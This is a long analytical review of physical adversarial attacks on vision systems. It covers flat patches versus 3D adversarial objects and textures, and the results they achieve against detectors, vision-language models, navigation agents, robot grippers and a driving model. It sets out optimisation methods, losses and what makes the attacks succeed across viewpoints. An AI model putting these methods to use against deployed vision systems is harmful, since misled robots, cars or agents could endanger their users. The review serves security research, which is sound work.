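Most of the patches in these tests were made with EOT, in which the attacker optimises a pattern over many sampled views. Yuan and Zhang compared four strengths of EOT on targeted attacks in CO3D. Without EOT, a patch had almost no effect outside its anchor view. Weak EOT, with in-plane rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, helped only slightly.

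The strong version, which was the default, rotated the pattern by up to 20 degrees, scaled it to between 0.7 and 1.25 times its size, and distorted its perspective. This greatly widened the range of distances and angles at which the patch worked. Even larger changes did not consistently improve the results further.

They also measured how much different parts of EOT contributed. Training with geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) gave almost all of the benefit across viewing angles. Training only with blur, noise and image compression, or only with lower camera resolution, left success near zero in most views. Adding these to the geometric changes helped a little, by making patches more stable over distance.

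Penalties commonly added for printing, which favour printable colours, smooth patterns or smaller changes, made much less difference and did little to change the range of views in which the patch worked. Smoothness gave small gains in views where the patch already worked fairly well. A patch may still need printable colours to work at all outside a computer.

These results show that a patch made for one anchor view, with moderate changes added, has a limited range, but not that every flat patch has such a narrow range. Yuan and Zhang did not optimise patches on photographs or renders from many sides of the scene, which an attacker could do.

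### Stop-sign pictures that work from the side

*AngleRoCL* reports the widest physical results for a flat pattern among the tests described here. Its patches make detectors report a stop sign where there is none. Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, produces the patches, which look like stop signs with some features changed, such as the colour or shape. The method teaches the generator a new "word" for patterns that a detector recognises from many angles. During training, software tilted each generated picture to nine horizontal angles between −75 and 75 degrees, and the method used scores from the detector YOLOv5 to improve the word.

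For the physical test, the researchers printed the patches on ordinary paper and photographed them beside a road at a fixed distance, from 15 horizontal angles between −70 and 70 degrees. They added the learned word to two existing methods of generating patches, NDDA and MAGIC. The average success rate over all angles and five detectors rose from 28.37% to 51.75% with NDDA and from 22.72% to 65.86% with MAGIC. An older kind of optimised patch, like that of Brown and colleagues, scored zero, but the researchers tested only one patch of that kind.

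The improvement held in other places, with MAGIC and the learned word averaging 61.87%, 55.33% and 69.07% at three physical sites. Results varied far more between detectors than between sites. In the main physical test, RT-DETR reported a stop sign in 89.60% of cases and YOLOv3 in only 27.73%.

This is strong evidence that flat patches can still work when the camera moves well to one side. The average includes views out to 70 degrees, the limit of the test, where a patch keeps only about a third of its head-on area. With the learned word, simulated views from −90 to 90 degrees gave averages of 36.02% for NDDA and 32.51% for MAGIC. *AngleRoCL* widens the range of angles at which a flat patch works, but no flat pattern can work at exactly 90 degrees or from behind.

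The simulated and physical averages cover different ranges of angles, but even if every simulated success had come from within 70 degrees, the simulated averages for that range would have been only about 46% and 42%, below the physical results. The scenes differed and the researchers hand-picked the printed patches, so this may not be a fair comparison. Still, tests with a pasted pattern can apparently underestimate the range of a physical patch as well as exaggerate it.

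Detectors learn from photographs of real stop signs at many angles, and a patch that keeps the features of a stop sign can benefit from that training. In simulated tests with the learned word, patches generated without removing any stop-sign features had an average success rate of 76.19%. Removing the octagonal shape lowered the rate to 43.01%, and removing the usual colour lowered it to 65.06%.

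Distance also mattered more for the altered patches. Patches that kept all the features lost only 4.4 points between close and far views, while those without the octagonal shape dropped from 51.71% to 20.42% when the patch shrank from about 30% of the picture to 5%. So part of the tolerance to angle and distance probably comes from the resemblance to a real sign. A pattern meant to make a detector miss an object, or to make a VLM give an unrelated answer, may not have this advantage.

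The researchers also optimised the pixels of a patch directly instead of teaching the generator a word. Those patches did well at the angles and on the detectors used in training, but poorly at other angles and on other detectors. This is closer to what Yuan and Zhang found.

### A flat patch made for many views

Direct optimisation can do better when it covers more views. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) placed a flat patch on a television in a simulated home to stop Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines objects, from finding the television. They optimised the pattern with a renderer that could compute how each part of it affected the detector, and tested it from positions around the object.

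| Pattern on the television | Views in which the detector missed it | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.01% | – |
| Random | 29.75% | 10.74 points |
| Optimised for one view | 74.38% | 55.37 points |
| Optimised for 20 views | 89.26% | 70.25 points |
| Optimised for 20 views, with adjusted transparency | 98.35% | 79.34 points |

The pattern made for one view worked in most positions, which is surprising given Yuan and Zhang's results. But the aim was easier, because the patch only had to make the detector miss the television, not report something specific. The cameras were also at the same height as the object, so the test didn't cover views from above or below. Chen, Tu and colleagues describe the test set as 100 unseen views, but all their percentages match whole-number counts out of 121. This suggests they also counted the 20 views used for optimisation, which would slightly inflate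 the results for patches optimised on those views.

An earlier attack that changed the texture of the whole object made the detector miss it in 85.12% of views, so a flat patch can work better than a full-surface texture. However, the two patterns came from different methods, unlike those in the matched comparison by Lee and colleagues.

Patches that worked from a wide range of views did less harm than one might expect when the camera was on a moving agent. In navigation tests with six kinds of object, the patches lowered the agent's average success rate from 94.85% to 72.46%. The agent still found the television in 60% of runs. The agent may need only a few good views to recognise its goal. The navigation tests also used a different renderer from the optimisation, without support for transparent materials, which could have weakened the patches.

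These results all come from simulation, so printed patches might not reach the same figures. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that flat patches made for a single view are the best an attacker can do.

### Patches aimed at vision-language models

Two recent black-box attacks target VLMs directly. They use only the model's answers, so they are relevant to commercial systems, but there is little evidence of how viewpoint affects them.

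Liu, Chen and Hu (2026) presented a printable patch at the AAAI conference in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*. The patch starts as a picture of an ordinary object. The attack tries small random changes to it, checks which ones bring the model's answer closer in meaning to a sentence the attacker chose, and moves the pattern in that direction, using up to 10,000 queries. Liu, Chen and Hu tested the patch on four older models: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2.

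To prepare the patch for real scenes, they varied the lighting, rotated the patch by up to 30 degrees, scaled it by up to 15% and bent it by up to 10% of its size. Scaling by 15% is equivalent to moving a camera from 1 metre away to between 0.87 and 1.18 metres. A tilt of about 26 degrees makes a patch look 10% narrower in one direction. These changes match the movement of a handheld camera in front of a desk better than that of a robot walking around the desk.

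The digital patch made the models give the exact target answer, "I don't know", in 84.7–87.5% of cases on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Liu and colleagues then printed their patches and took 100 photographs. The models gave the exact answer in 71.5–75.7% of cases, a fairly small drop.

That is good evidence that printed patches can control the answers of these VLMs. But the results do not list distances, viewing angles or a separate success rate for steep views. The photographs may have been mostly close to head-on or taken from all sides, so the results do not show whether the patches work over a narrow or wide range of angles. The attack therefore neither refutes the limits of flat patches nor confirms that they apply to VLMs.

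Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) work under similar constraints in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*. "Hard-label" means the attacker sees only the model's final answer, not its confidence. Their method divides a picture into 49 tiles and blanks out each one in turn to see how much the answer changes. It then replaces the most sensitive tiles, four at most, with noise and improves the noise through further queries.

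They mostly scored the answer's similarity to the attacker's chosen text from 0 to 1 instead of reporting a success rate. On four open models, the similarity rose from 0.37–0.52 for clean pictures to 0.80–0.88 for attacked ones. It reached 0.759 on GPT-4V and 0.772 on Claude 3.5, both now several generations old. Blanking out tiles without adding a pattern had little effect, so the pattern caused most of the increase.

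Random rotation lowered the scores of the four open models only to 0.76–0.83. But this test rotated a finished digital picture, with its tiles already in the right places, rather than moving a camera around a scene. The attack chooses tiles by their position in one picture. If the camera moved, the sensitive parts of the scene would appear in other tiles, and a printed pattern would shift with the surface it was on. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for camera angles, lighting or sensor noise. Their results show that small regions can steer a VLM, but the range of conditions in which such an attack would work remains unknown.

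Using the figures for classifiers and detectors to fill this gap is risky, and *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) gives some idea of how risky. Liang and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of six detectors and five compact VLMs, and pasted it onto the middle of a person in a photograph. The VLMs had to give the coordinates of a box around the person. The study counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, to exclude failures caused by covering part of the body.

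The patches defeated the detectors in 18.2–78.3% of these pictures and the VLMs in 9.2% (MiniCPM-V 4.6) to 57.7% (InternVL3-2B). The ranges overlap so much that the choice of model mattered more than whether it was a detector or a VLM. On unfamiliar street scenes, InternVL3-2B's failure rate fell to 35.4%, while Qwen3-VL-2B's rose from 20.1% to 39.7%. A patch's success rate against a detector is therefore a poor guide to its success against any particular VLM, even when the viewpoint is fixed.

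The patterns also differed, with a lot of fine detail in patches for detectors and shapes resembling text in those for VLMs. Distance removes fine detail first, so the VLM patches might have a different range, but Liang and colleagues did not vary the camera's distance or angle.

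## What a 3D adversarial object preserves as the camera moves

A flat pattern takes up less of the image as the camera moves to the side, however well an attacker prepares it. A solid object avoids this problem because some part of it always faces the camera. But that part changes as the camera moves, so the amount of pattern in the image can stay steady while the pattern itself changes.

### The footprint of a cube

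Suppose a camera looks at a cube of side *s* from far enough away that perspective hardly matters. Each visible face contributes its area times the cosine of its own viewing angle, just as a flat patch does. Let *n* be an arrow of length 1 that points from the cube to the camera, with components *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ along the cube's edges. The cosines are then the sizes of these components, and the footprint is

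$$A = s^{2}\,\big(|n_1| + |n_2| + |n_3|\big)$$

Multiplying by (*f*/*d*)² converts this area to pixels. The squares of the three components add up to 1, so the sum in brackets is between 1 and √3. The footprint is *s*² when the camera squarely faces one side, and about 1.73 *s*² when it points straight at a corner.

The figures below compare a cube standing on a desk with a flat patch of the same width lying beside it. The camera starts directly overhead (0 degrees) and comes down to desk height (90 degrees). Areas are in multiples of *s*², and the ranges cover the different sides from which the camera could approach the cube.

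| Viewing angle | Flat patch | Cube | Top face's share of the cube's footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.37–1.57 | 55–63% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.37–1.72 | 29–37% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 1.16–1.57 | 11–15% |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00–1.41 | 0% |

The footprint of the cube's top shrinks exactly as the flat patch's does, but the sides add more than the top loses. Averaged over every possible direction, a single printed face has a footprint of a quarter of *s*², and the whole cube has one of 1.5 *s*². The cube's average footprint is six times as large, but so is its printed surface, so it has the same average footprint per square centimetre of print as the patch.

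### What each side has to carry

A camera facing one corner of the cube sees three faces, and a camera facing the opposite corner sees the other three. The cube covers the same area in both images, but they share no part of the pattern. If the cube sits on a desk, the views from above it differ less, because they all include the top. At 30 degrees from vertical, the top makes up more than half of the visible surface in the image, so a good pattern there could be enough to mislead the network with little help from the sides. At 80 degrees, the top makes up 15% at most, so the pattern on the sides has to produce nearly all of the effect.

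The visible surface of a rounded object changes gradually as the camera moves. If a distant camera at desk height moves δ degrees around an upright cylinder, 1 − δ/180 of the surface it first saw stays in view. After 60 degrees, a third of that surface is out of sight, and the strip that used to face the camera is tilted by 60 degrees and half as wide in the image. Each small piece of a solid object is foreshortened in the same way as a flat patch. The object still covers a similar area of the image because other pieces turn towards the camera, but the attack keeps working only if the network responds to those pieces too.

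Tests that change an object's texture but keep its shape show that the effect depends largely on the pattern. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues gave objects in simulated robot tasks several different textures. The robot, controlled by the vision-language-action model OpenVLA, failed in 24.1% of tasks with the ordinary textures, 31.1% with random noise and 88.1% with the optimised texture. Painting the object plain green, red, yellow or blue raised the failure rate by at most 8.8 percentage points in any of the four groups of tasks. The object's shape and size stayed the same, so a large and stable footprint is not enough to produce the optimised texture's effect. Chen, Tu and colleagues found a similar result with flat patches on a television, where a random pattern had only a small fraction of the optimised one's effect.

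### Averaging over camera poses

To find a texture that works from many sides, attackers apply EOT to camera poses sampled around the object. They look for the surface colours with the lowest average loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from what the attacker wants:

$$T^{*} = \underset{T}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[L\big(f(R(T,v))\big)\Big]$$

where *T* is the texture, *v* a camera pose from the range *V*, *R* the renderer, *f* the model and *L* the loss.

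The renderer has to be differentiable, so that the attacker can compute how each surface colour affects the loss. The weighted-sum model of rendering used by Athalye and colleagues makes it clear what each pose contributes. If *Mᵥ(i,j)* is the weight of texture point *j* in pixel *pᵢ* for pose *v*, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial T_j}\,\mathbb{E}_{v}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\sum_i M_v(i,j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\Big]$$

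When a pose puts point *j* on the far side of the object, all the point's weights are zero, so the pose doesn't affect its colour. Each side therefore gets its pattern only from the poses that show it, and a side that never appears in the samples keeps its starting colours. When several poses show the same spot at different tilts, the same colours have to work in all of them.

A solid adversarial object is harder to prepare than a flat image. In simulation, Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 altered flat images and 200 altered textures for solid objects (10 shapes with 20 target labels each). The classifier InceptionV3 gave the attacker's label to the images in 96.4% of views on average, and to the objects in 83.4%. Results varied much more for the objects, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points compared with 4.4 for the images. The visible change to the objects was also about 100 times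 as large by their measure. The comparison is loose, because the images only had to withstand small changes, such as rotations of up to 22.5 degrees within the picture, while the objects could turn in any direction.

A high average success rate does not mean that a texture works from every pose. A texture that always worked from five sixths of all directions and never from the rest would also score 83%. Athalye and colleagues point out that their method doesn't guarantee success outside the sampled range either.

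However, the pattern often affected the classifier even from viewpoints where it failed to produce the target label. In simulation, the classifier gave the altered objects their true label in only 1.1% of views, compared with 68.8% for unaltered ones. When it did not label the turtle a rifle, its most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", so the texture still pushed it towards weapons from many of those viewpoints.

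### Sampling poses for a moving robot

When the camera is on a robot's wrist, the texture affects which views come next because it changes where the robot goes. Lee and colleagues therefore ran the simulated gripper for short stretches with the current texture and sampled the poses it passed through. As the texture got better at attracting the gripper, the sample included more of the views that occur when the gripper is attracted.

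The loss has two parts. The first is small when the gripper's next movement points it at the adversarial object and brings it closer. The second uses a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each region of the image influences the network's output, and is small when that influence shifts from the soup can to the adversarial object. The adversarial bottle attracted the gripper in 80.4% of trials with both parts, 78.1% with only the movement part, and 73.8% with only the saliency part, so either part alone worked nearly as well as both.

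Robot simulators usually can't compute gradients for surface colours. Lee and colleagues and Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore used the simulator to render the scene and a separate differentiable renderer to render only the adversarial object, which they then inserted into the simulator's image. The second renderer has to place the object exactly where the simulator does. When Chen, Huang and colleagues left out that alignment, the texture made OpenVLA fail in 65.8% of tasks instead of 88.1%, so a texture optimised with the wrong geometry loses part of its effect. When there was no attack, using two aligned renderers changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues ran all their final tests with the simulator's own renderer, so their results can't depend on a texture that only exploits quirks of the differentiable renderer.

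### A slab and a bottle in the same simulation

Lee and colleagues' March 2026 comparison of a flat and a solid attack is the closest match available. In the simulator ManiSkill3, the researchers trained a free-floating gripper's ResNet18 network by trial and error to reach a soup can. They had full access to this network when they made the textures.

The same optimisation over many camera poses produced both the mustard bottle's texture and the flat pattern on top of a thin slab. This makes the pattern a stronger flat attack than a patch made for a single anchor view, but poses near edge-on probably had little influence on its colours because the slab covers so few pixels in them.

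Lee and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each setting, with 60 steps each. In the table, "went to it" is the targeted success rate and "missed the can" is the attack success rate (ASR).

| Viewing angle | Slab: went to it | Bottle: went to it | Slab: missed the can | Bottle: missed the can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 10–20° | 61.4% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
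| 30–40° | 46.4% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 50–60° | 27.0% | 51.0% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |
| Average | 39.90% | 57.90% | 60.58% | 69.20% |

The slab and the bottle worked about equally well when seen from nearly head-on. As the viewing angle increased, the gap in targeted success widened, and beyond 60 degrees the bottle attracted the gripper more than twice as often as the slab. The gap in total failures stayed much smaller, averaging 9 points compared with 18 for targeted success.

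As the viewing angle increased, the slab's ability to draw the gripper to itself fell faster than its ability to make the gripper miss the can. Between the first and last rows, its targeted success fell by 85%, while its total failures fell by only 43%. When the gripper missed the can, it went to the slab in 95% of episodes near head-on and 24% at 70 to 90 degrees. For the bottle, this share fell from 99% to 60%.

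Lee and colleagues write on their project page that the efficacy of 2D patches "collapses" at oblique angles. This accurately describes the targeted results but not the total failures, because the gripper still missed the can in 44.2% of the steepest episodes with the slab. Getting a gripper to reach an object requires a consistent signal over many frames, while making it miss only requires enough disturbance to prevent a recovery. Perhaps the gripper often started towards the slab, lost the signal on the way and ran out of steps.

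The bottle weakened too, losing more than half of its targeted success between the first and last rows. Shrinkage can't easily explain this, because a bottle is taller than it is wide and, if it stood upright, would have covered more pixels from the side than from above. Either the texture on the bottle's sides was less effective, or the gripper's starting positions made the attacker's task harder.

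The slab's targeted success drops more than its visible area does. At 40 to 50 degrees, a flat surface keeps about 71% of its head-on area, but the slab's targeted success has fallen to 42% of its starting level. The compression of the pattern may account for some of the difference. Success also need not be proportional to area, because a small loss of influence in each frame can add up over 60 steps.

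### How precise the comparison is

With 500 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. But the bottle's rates in the first seven ranges are whole percentages, whereas 500 episodes would normally give fractions like those for the slab. Lee and colleagues may have rounded these rates, or run only 100 episodes per range, which would widen the margin to about 10 points. With that wider margin, the bottle's 5-point advantage near head-on and its rise from 62% to 64% could easily be chance, but the gaps of more than 20 points at steep angles are too large to be.

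The angles in the table probably describe where each episode started. Lee and colleagues define their configurations by the gripper's initial position relative to the adversarial object. The gripper then moved, so an episode that began at 75 degrees may have included quite different views. The table is therefore a better guide to how a robot would behave when approaching from a given side than to how the network responds to a single picture from that angle.

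The absolute success rates don't carry over to other tests, either. The bottle scored 80.4% in Lee and colleagues' tests by distance, which is higher than its targeted success rate in even the best range of angles here. A different mix of angles alone can't explain that, so the starting distances or some other condition must also have differed.

The result holds across several networks, at least for the bottle. In other tests, the texture optimised on ResNet18 attracted the gripper in 79.1% of trials with that network, 71.2% with the related ResNet34, 59.7% with VGG16 and 56.7% with Inception-v3. But all four are image networks without language, and the published results don't include the same test for the slab.

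### Is it the pixels or the pattern?

At steep angles, the bottle fills more of the image with adversarial pixels than the slab does. Lee and colleagues illustrate this difference and offer it as the reason for the bottle's advantage, but they do not adjust the success rates for it. The bottle might succeed more often only because more of it is visible. In that case, a large enough patch would work just as well, and the advantage would come from size rather than from a texture that works from every side.

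To test this, a flat square would need about three times its original area at 60 degrees, and seven to nine times at 80 degrees, to match the footprint of the cube in the earlier example. It would still look squeezed in one direction, and at 90 degrees no size would be enough. Yuan and Zhang found that larger patches succeeded more often but that every size still failed at steep angles, which suggests that extra pixels alone don't solve the problem. Their result doesn't show whether the same is true for Lee and colleagues' robot, because Yuan and Zhang attacked classifiers and detectors and did not enlarge their patches to keep the footprint constant as the angle changed.

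Shape could matter as well as size. The policy had learned to reach for a can, and a bottle looks more like a can than a slab does. When Lee and colleagues optimised textures for other solid shapes, targeted success was 60.0% for a dog and 63.2% for a duck, compared with 79.1% for the bottle. These differences between solid shapes are about as large as the average gap between slab and bottle, so some of that gap may have little to do with flatness.

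There is good evidence that the bottle's shape does not attract the gripper by itself. When Lee and colleagues gave the same bottle a texture optimised only to disturb the policy, the gripper went to it in 0.04% of trials, so the attraction comes from the targeted texture. There is no such check for the slab, but a plain slab seems unlikely to attract a gripper that a brightly patterned bottle does not.

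Total failures are harder to interpret, because any unfamiliar object may confuse a robot. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) laid a 25 cm patch under the object that a simulated robot had to handle. They tested several robot policies, including two world action models, FastWAM and LaWAM, which choose movements and also predict how the scene will change. FastWAM completed 95.5% of its tasks without a patch, 62.25% with a random pattern and 32.5% with the strongest optimised one. The drop with the random pattern was therefore more than half as large as the drop with the strongest optimised one. In one group of tasks, the random pattern did slightly more harm than one of the two optimised patterns. LaWAM was much less sensitive to the random pattern, completing 92.25% of its tasks with it, down from 99% without a patch.

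Some of the slab's 44.2% at the steepest angles could likewise come simply from having a strange object on the table. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions from which the policy could succeed, but they did not measure how often it fails next to an ordinary slab. Without that figure, one can't compute the attack gain, and the slab's remaining effect may be smaller than it looks.

### A control for the number of pixels

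A simulator could separate the effect of pixel count from that of the pattern, because the renderer can identify which pixels belong to the bottle. In every frame, it would show the adversarial texture on only as many of the bottle's pixels as the slab would cover from the same position, and draw the rest of the bottle with its ordinary label. Shape, policy and starting positions would stay the same. If targeted success at 70 to 90 degrees fell from 34% to about the slab's 11%, the bottle's advantage would come mostly from showing more adversarial pixels. If it stayed near 34%, the advantage would come from the bottle's shape or from having a pattern that faces the camera. A bottle and a slab with ordinary colours would provide the missing baseline for total failures.

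Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had already limited an adversarial pattern to part of a solid object in *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?*. They optimised patterns shaped like letters such as G and H on 3D models of people, to hide the people from the detectors YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. The rest of each model kept its normal appearance, and the same pattern had to work on three different bodies. But they optimised over views only 10 degrees to either side, where a flat surface keeps 98% of its head-on area. To separate the effect of footprint from that of texture, the test would have to go beyond 60 degrees, where the slab and the bottle differ most.

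## Results of 3D attacks on vision-language models

The robot policy in Lee and colleagues' comparison of a slab and a bottle took no instructions in words. Other researchers have used adversarial patterns on solid objects to successfully attack three kinds of system that do combine vision with language: agents that navigate buildings, a model that answers questions about driving, and robot arms that follow written commands. It is less clear how much the solid shape contributed to this success, because the flat attacks in these studies often differed from the 3D ones in other ways too.

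### Navigation agents that map a building

In *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) presented AdvOF, an attack on agents that move through a building to reach a named object. They tested it on the agents VLMaps, CoW, CLIP-Fields and ORION.

In these agents, a language model picks out the objects and actions in the user's instruction. The agent takes colour and depth pictures of its surroundings, and a VLM turns them into features, which are lists of numbers that the agent can compare with words. The agent stores these features on a map. To find a chair, it turns the word "chair" into features, looks for the best match on the map and goes there. The VLMs in these tests included CLIP and LSeg, which output match scores instead of sentences.

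A map built from many pictures is a natural defence against an attack that works from only one side. Suppose the agent averages the features from every picture of the same spot. Suppose also that "chair" beats "table" by 0.3 in each picture where the attack fails, and "table" beats "chair" by 0.3 in each picture where it works. If the attack works in a share *q* of the pictures, the average lead of "table" is

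$$0.3\,q - 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3\,(2q-1)$$

and the wrong label wins only if the attack works in more than half of the pictures. Real maps may combine pictures differently, but any of them should favour a pattern that works from many sides.

AdvOF represents the object as a cloud of coloured points and looks for a small change δ to them:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; L_{3D}(O+\delta,\,O)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\,w_v\,L_{2D}(O_v+\delta_v)\,\big]$$

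Here *O* is the original object, and *O*ᵥ and δᵥ are the object and the change as they appear in view *v*. The first term keeps the colours and shape close to the original. In a targeted attack, the second term is small when the object's features resemble those of both a picture of the attacker's chosen object and the word for it, while the background's features stay the same.

The weight *w*ᵥ decides how much each view counts:

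$$w_v=\frac{c_v+N_v/N}{\sum_u \left(c_u+N_u/N\right)}$$

where *c*ᵥ is the confidence with which other software finds the object in the view, and *N*ᵥ/*N* is the object's relative size there, measured in pixels. Take a close view with a confidence of 0.9 and a relative size of 0.5, and a distant one with 0.5 and 0.05. If these were the only two views, the close one would get 72% of the weight. Plain EOT would give each of them half. The optimisation therefore works hardest on views that show the object well, which makes sense if those views also dominate the map, but it may leave the object weaker from far away or when something partly hides it.

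Xie and colleagues also had to keep changes made for one view from undoing those made for another. AdvOF goes through the views one at a time and checks whether the latest change has altered the pattern, or its effect, too much in the previous view. If so, it rejects the change and tries again more cautiously. After too many failures, it skips the view, so the finished object may lack a good pattern for some directions.

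The researchers ran all the tests in Habitat, a simulator that displays 3D scans of real buildings. For each agent and dataset, they chose 20 scenes, ten objects per scene and ten instructions per object, which makes 2,000 combinations. They changed the recorded colour and depth data for the object and had the agent rebuild its map from the result. This is less demanding than a physical test, since they didn't paint or print any objects. They also imitated some physical disturbances with image processing. Shearing and random noise weakened the attack more than changes in brightness did.

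Researchers compared AdvOF with four earlier attacks. MF adds faint noise to a whole picture, and AdvCLIP adds a patch optimised separately for each picture. ST and TT3D alter 3D objects but target older vision models. In one example, the VLM's confidence in the correct label, "chair", fell from 0.44 to 0.41 with MF and to 0.13 with AdvCLIP. With AdvOF, the VLM labelled the chair a table with a confidence of 0.81.

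That is a single example and may not be typical. A better test used 20 pictures of each object from new viewpoints. From these viewpoints, the two picture-based attacks failed to mislead the VLMs, ST and TT3D worked inconsistently, and AdvOF kept much of its effect. AdvOF also disrupted the agent's other tasks less than MF, whose noise affected the whole scene.

These results are good evidence that an attack on a mapping agent has to stay consistent between views. They are much weaker evidence about how solid objects compare with flat ones, because neither flat attack is much like a printed patch optimised for many views. MF's noise isn't attached to anything in the building, and AdvCLIP's patch changes from picture to picture. The comparison with ST and TT3D may be more informative. Like AdvOF, they alter solid objects, but only AdvOF was optimised against the match between images and words,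 so a solid shape was apparently not enough by itself.

An attack also works better when the attacker knows which type of VLM the target uses. When Xie and colleagues moved an attack to a different image encoder within the same type of VLM, its performance fell by at most 25.0%. Placing the same object in new scenes reduced its performance by at most 7.9%. Moving the attack to an agent with a different VLM weakened it far more, to roughly the level that the earlier attacks reached with full access to their target.

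The harm to a navigation task also depends on when the agent needs the altered object. If the object comes early in an instruction with several goals, the agent ends up in the wrong part of the building and tends to miss the later goals too. If the object comes last, the agent has already reached the other goals.

The earlier *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (2024) attacked HAMT, an agent that chooses its route directly from the instruction and the pictures. The attack used differentiable rendering to change the appearance of objects in a simulated scene, and the altered objects still affected HAMT when it received new instructions in the same scene. So an agent can be vulnerable even without a map of VLM features.

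### A camouflaged car and a driving model

In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) covered a whole car with an adversarial texture to mislead Dolphins, a VLM that describes driving scenes and suggests what to do, answering in sentences. They had full access to the model and ran their tests in the driving simulator CARLA. They call the attack physical because someone could paint the texture on a real car, but they did not paint one.

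Attacks on a detector usually push a score for a label or a box up or down. A driving VLM produces free text, so it has no single score to push. Kong and colleagues instead targeted the features inside the model, in the image encoder and in the projector, the part that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Their attack minimises

$$L_d=\sum_{l}\frac{\alpha_l}{|Z_l|}\sum_{i\in Z_l}\cos\big(F_l(X)_i,\;F_l(X_{\text{adv}})_i\big)$$

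where *X* is a picture with the ordinary car and *X*_adv the same picture with the camouflaged one. *F*ₗ(·)ᵢ is feature *i* at layer *l*, *Z*ₗ is the set of features that the texture already changes noticeably, and αₗ is the weight of the layer. The cosine is 1 when two features point in the same direction, so making it small drives the two pictures apart inside the model.

This formula does not include the user's question, so the same texture can disturb the answers to many questions. However, the attack is untargeted, because it pushes the features away from the correct ones without controlling where they end up.

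The researchers measured how often each texture changed the model's output in planning, prediction and perception tasks.

| Attack | What it covers | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture | Car | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DGA | Patch | 28% | 20% | 10% |
| DAS | Car | 36% | 16% | 5% |
| FCA | Car | 26% | 24% | 4% |
| RAUCA | Car | 14% | 40% | 18% |
| Universal Camouflage Attack | Car | 78% | 56% | 28% |

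Averaged over the three tasks, the new attack succeeded in 54% of cases. The older whole-car textures averaged 18–24%, about the same as the 19% of the DGA patch. Covering the whole car therefore gave these older attacks little or no advantage over a patch. They were all designed for other vision systems, and the big improvement came when the attack targeted the VLM's own features. (DGA was made for detectors that look down from aircraft, so a patch made for Dolphins might have done better too.)

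An ablation, which tests a method with some of its parts removed, showed a similar pattern. Targeting features in both the encoder and the projector, without special treatment of viewpoint or distance, already gave an average of 45%. Changing the mix of camera angles raised this to 50%, and training at several image scales raised it to 54%.

Kong and colleagues started with equal numbers of pictures from camera pitches of 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees, but the attack often failed at 22.5 degrees, so they used three times as many pictures from that angle. This approach gives most weight to the views where the attack does worst, whereas AdvOF gives most weight to views that show the object clearly. A texture designed to fool a mapping agent can still work if it fails in some views, but a driving model may have to decide from whatever view it has.

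#### What the distances and angles mean

Kong and colleagues report a success rate of 78% at 5 metres, 30 to 40 percentage points above most of the other attacks, and 56% at 10 metres. The attack remained fairly effective at 10 metres, given that the car covers only about a quarter as many pixels as it does at 5 metres.

These two numbers are the same as the success rates for planning and prediction in the table. That could be a coincidence, but it makes it hard to tell which tasks the distance test covers. Neither number can be a simple average over all three tasks, since both are above the overall average of 54%. I would not use them to draw a precise curve of success against distance.

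Pitch is the up-and-down tilt of the camera. Kong and colleagues do not define its zero point, but a CARLA camera with zero pitch looks straight ahead, so 22.5 degrees most likely means a low view of the car and 67.5 degrees a view from well above. The viewing angle for flat patches is instead measured from the perpendicular to the surface. A camera at a pitch of 67.5 degrees therefore sees the car's flat roof at a viewing angle of 22.5 degrees. At a pitch of 22.5 degrees, it sees the roof at 67.5 degrees and mostly sees the car's sides.

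The attack got weaker as the pitch got smaller, although it still beat the other attacks at 22.5 degrees, the lowest angle tested. The angles are probably measured from the horizontal, in which case the success rate on the road could be lower than 56%, because a driver's view is lower still. A camera behind a windscreen is perhaps 0.7 metres higher than the middle of the car in front, which gives a pitch of only about 4 degrees at 10 metres. At that distance, a pitch of 22.5 degrees would put the camera almost 4 metres above the middle of the car, more like a traffic camera. If the angles are measured from the vertical instead, the attack was weakest from above, and this reason to expect a lower success rate on the road no longer applies.

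#### Changed wording and changed decisions

Kong and colleagues also compared the wording of the model's answers with and without the texture, on a scale where identical answers score 1. The average similarity was 0.41 with their attack and 0.60 with a random texture, so a random texture was enough to cause about two thirds of the drop. When a language model rated the content of the answers out of 10, the random texture scored 8.2 and the attack 4.3. By this measure, the random texture accounted for only about a third of the drop. The random texture changed none of the decisions in the table.

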